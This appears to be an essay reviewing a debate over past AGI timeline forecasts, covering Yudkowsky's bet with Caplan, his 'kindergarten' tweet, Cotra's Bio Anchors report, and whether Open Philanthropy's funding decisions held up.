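These are even odds only if you ignore 13 years of interest, as people usually do. At a real interest rate of 2% a year, $100 grows to $129 by 2030, so the bet breaks even if the chance of doom is about 35%. At 5.5%, it breaks even with no chance of doom, and Caplan said he regarded the bet mainly as a wager that real interest rates would stay below that level. Another economist, Scott Sumner, asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since mortgages would also go unpaid if the world ended.

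Yudkowsky commented the same day that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance", but he allowed people to draw some conclusion from it. When he was joking about what to ask of Caplan's luck, he intuitively felt that survival until 2030 was the most he could reasonably request.

The bet is also a weak test of when AGI will arrive. If AGI comes in 2028 and leaves people alive, Yudkowsky loses the money even though AGI came early. Karnofsky's own bet with Caplan is a better test of timing. Caplan writes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky wins $5,000 if AI has dramatically changed the world economy, for better or worse, by the end of 2044, and that a fourfold rise in world output is one way to win.

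Nobody else would take Yudkowsky's side of the bet for nine years. Then, in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced that Greg Colburn had accepted $250 in return for $500 on the same date and terms. In under four years Colburn would owe double what he received, so at 2% interest the bet makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of doom at about 46% or more. His bet is therefore a much clearer statement of belief than Yudkowsky's.

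#### The child who might reach kindergarten

Yudkowsky's other famous date comes from a tweet he wrote just after ChatGPT appeared. The full text, quoted in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, shows that he was trying to calm people down. He guessed that merely scaling up ChatGPT would not produce AGI, and that AGI would take surprisingly long from there. People often quote only the last sentence, which says that parents conceiving that month "may have a fair chance of their child living to see kindergarten".

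A participant in the discussion calculated that such a child would start kindergarten in September 2028. If "a fair chance" means 50%, Yudkowsky's median date for AI killing everyone was late 2028. The phrase could just as easily mean 30% or 70%, which would make the median years earlier or later.

His 2021 essay on Bio Anchors is firmer evidence that he expected AGI fairly early. In it he made the vague but serious concession that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median date for AGI well before 2050.

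### Whose dates were more accurate?

| Who and when | Event | Median date | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Future of Humanity Institute staff, 2017 | AGI | 2034 (middle of the group) | Written down then, released in 2025 |
| Yudkowsky, 2017 | AI ends the world | About 2030, ignoring interest | Inferred from a half-serious bet |
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | About 2050 | Published draft |
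| Karnofsky, 2021 | Transformative AI | 2060 | Published |
| Yudkowsky, December 2022 | AI kills everyone | Late 2028 | Inferred from a half-serious tweet |

One participant objected to calling any of these dates bad, because nothing in the "event" column has happened yet. That is too strict, since later evidence can make a date look more or less likely, but it is a good reason not to treat the matter as settled. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten judged that a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer seemed plausible.

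The researcher Matthew Barnett disagreed because Cotra had set a very demanding standard. Her forecast was for software that could make the world economy grow ten times as fast, at 20% to 30% a year, if used wherever profitable. Barnett's median for this was around 2045, and he thought 2050 was still reasonable. Much of the apparent gap between Cotra and her critics comes from comparing her date for this event with their dates for AGI.

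The participant who worked out the kindergarten date tried to compare when Cotra and Yudkowsky expected AI that could kill all humans and then run the economy without them. He guessed that Cotra's median in 2020 would have been about 2056, and he took Yudkowsky's to be between 2028 and 2030. He argued that Yudkowsky's forecast would turn out better if such AI came before 2037, and Cotra's if it came later. He thought there was a 55% chance it would come by then, so he considered Yudkowsky only very slightly ahead.

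The tie could come between about 2037 and 2042, depending on how each of them spread their probability. The comparison also uses one forecast from 2020 and another mostly from 2022, by which time Cotra had moved her median to 2040. Using her 2022 date, with the same six years added, moves the tie to between 2035 and 2039. If transformative AI arrived soon, that would clearly favour Yudkowsky. Cotra gave it only a 10% chance by 2031, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, while anyone with a median of 2029 gave it more than 50%.

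But Yudkowsky gets this credit only if the jokes count as forecasts, and if they do, being early must also count against him. Someone whose median date for AI killing everyone was late 2028, and who assumed the same chance each year, would have put the chance of it happening by the end of 2026 at 37%.

Karnofsky's defence was that hardly anyone had been both as specific and more accurate. This holds up against Yudkowsky, whose public remarks were too vague to score, but is weaker against Legg and Shah, who had already given specific earlier dates. Karnofsky also said Kokotajlo had been more correct in an exchange at the time. On dates alone, people outside this dispute have the best record so far.

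### Is "I don't know" better than a wrong model?

Yudkowsky rejected the comparison of dates because he thought "I don't know" was a better answer than a wrong model. He had told Cotra that neither of them knew the date and that her premises were clearly false. He thought it was fair for her to ask which way she was wrong, and had said that *if* she insisted on an answer, her dates were too late.

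Yudkowsky's critic answered that people also reveal their forecasts by what they attack. According to the critic, Yudkowsky had argued hard against 2050 and called people who believed in that date fools, which would be very unfair if AGI came after 2037. The critic added that Yudkowsky had publicly resisted very early dates only once, in the kindergarten tweet. Yudkowsky replied that he had privately disliked the title of *AI 2027* because it would sacrifice credibility when 2027 came, but had not bothered to object. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, said an objection would probably have changed the title, and Yudkowsky noted this as a possible error.

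Shah defended Bio Anchors by adapting Churchill's joke about democracy, calling it the worst way to forecast AI except for all the others that people have tried. Another participant asked whether an argument can be the best available and still deserve almost no weight. If AGI is coming in 2050, there should be more good arguments for 2050 than for other years. But people can invent a bad argument for any year, so finding a bad argument for 2050 is hardly evidence that AGI will arrive then.

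Shah accepted much of this criticism but thought more highly of Bio Anchors. He gave it a moderate chance of being a generally good framework with many wrong details. He conceded that one crucial assumption, that human inventions lag behind nature by about the same factor in different fields, rested on an eight-page document. He suggested testing the assumption by repeating the comparison with the technology of 1950 or 2000, but did not think Open Philanthropy should have made this a priority.

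Kokotajlo's experience is the best test of the method. He could get 2030 from the same spreadsheet that gave Cotra 2050. Yudkowsky concluded that people start with an intuition and then look for numbers to match it. Kokotajlo said that working through the model had changed his intuition, but he agreed that intuition still played a central part and that people generally fit models to what they already believe.

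Both points are consistent with a framework that helps people locate a disagreement but does little to resolve it. Cotra and Kokotajlo could see exactly which inputs they disputed, and Cotra later changed some of hers, which nobody could do with Yudkowsky's view. But a reader who took the report's 2050 date as a finding was relying on Cotra's judgement about those inputs, even though it looked like a calculation.

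A comment under *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* retells an old story in which an engineer fixes a machine with one chalk mark and bills $5 for the mark and $495 for knowing where to put it. The commenter says any bureaucracy can produce a 169-page report for the $5, but that the knowledge worth $495 is mostly too informal to write down.

Even if one of the critics knew better, a funder in 2020 had no way to tell which one. Yudkowsky's record was not much help. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that he made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction about technology at each stage of his career, and he had recently bet against AlphaGo.

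Another commenter there described a more useful way of saying "I don't know". In 2015 this person had to estimate the 2025 market for carbon fibre in cars, and found that reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart. The commenter explained this to their bosses, declined to publish a number, and instead supplied a chart of what might happen and how to respond in each case. Cotra could have done something similar, since her anchors differed by far more.

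### Were the decisions good?

Karnofsky argued that a poor forecast doesn't show a poor decision, since any chance of advanced AI by 2036 from 10% to 50% justified urgent action. Between 2016 and 2022 he had also spent significant time on what Open Philanthropy should do if it were ten, five or even three years away. Shah thought Open Philanthropy's approach looked great in hindsight because, when almost everyone considered AGI remote, it put a lot of effort behind a thin argument that AGI had a real chance of arriving within two decades.

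The defence works well for the decision to enter the field, but less well for how much to spend and how fast. Suppose a funder divides her budget between work that helps only if AI comes early and work that helps only if it comes late. Each doubling of spending on either kind adds a fixed benefit, which is three times as large for the early-AI work. She should spend 25% of her budget on that work if the chance of early AI is 10%, and 75% if the chance is 50%. Either probability justifies acting, but the resulting programmes would be very different.

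Karnofsky also argued that following the people who forecast the earliest dates for AGI would often have made things worse. Many of them wanted more money for technical alignment research and less for policy. Some also aimed to maximise the amount of money spent, and he says he would not want more of that attitude even if AGI were a year away. His point about policy is reasonable, given how much attention governments now pay to AI, but it is his own assessment of alternatives that nobody tried.

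Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who knew the Oxford group, valued the reports as earnest attempts to work things out in public, even where he disagreed with them. Yudkowsky accepted that Open Philanthropy's staff had been earnest, but replied, "There are higher things to aspire to in life besides earnest error." He believed they had never noticed how hard it is to keep funders' and friends' opinions from influencing a forecast.

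More accurate forecasts of when AGI would arrive would not have settled some of the most disputed choices, such as Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI. One participant wondered whether that grant was the real grievance behind the argument. Someone who expected AGI within ten years could have supported the grant as a way to influence a leading laboratory, or opposed it for fear of speeding that laboratory up.
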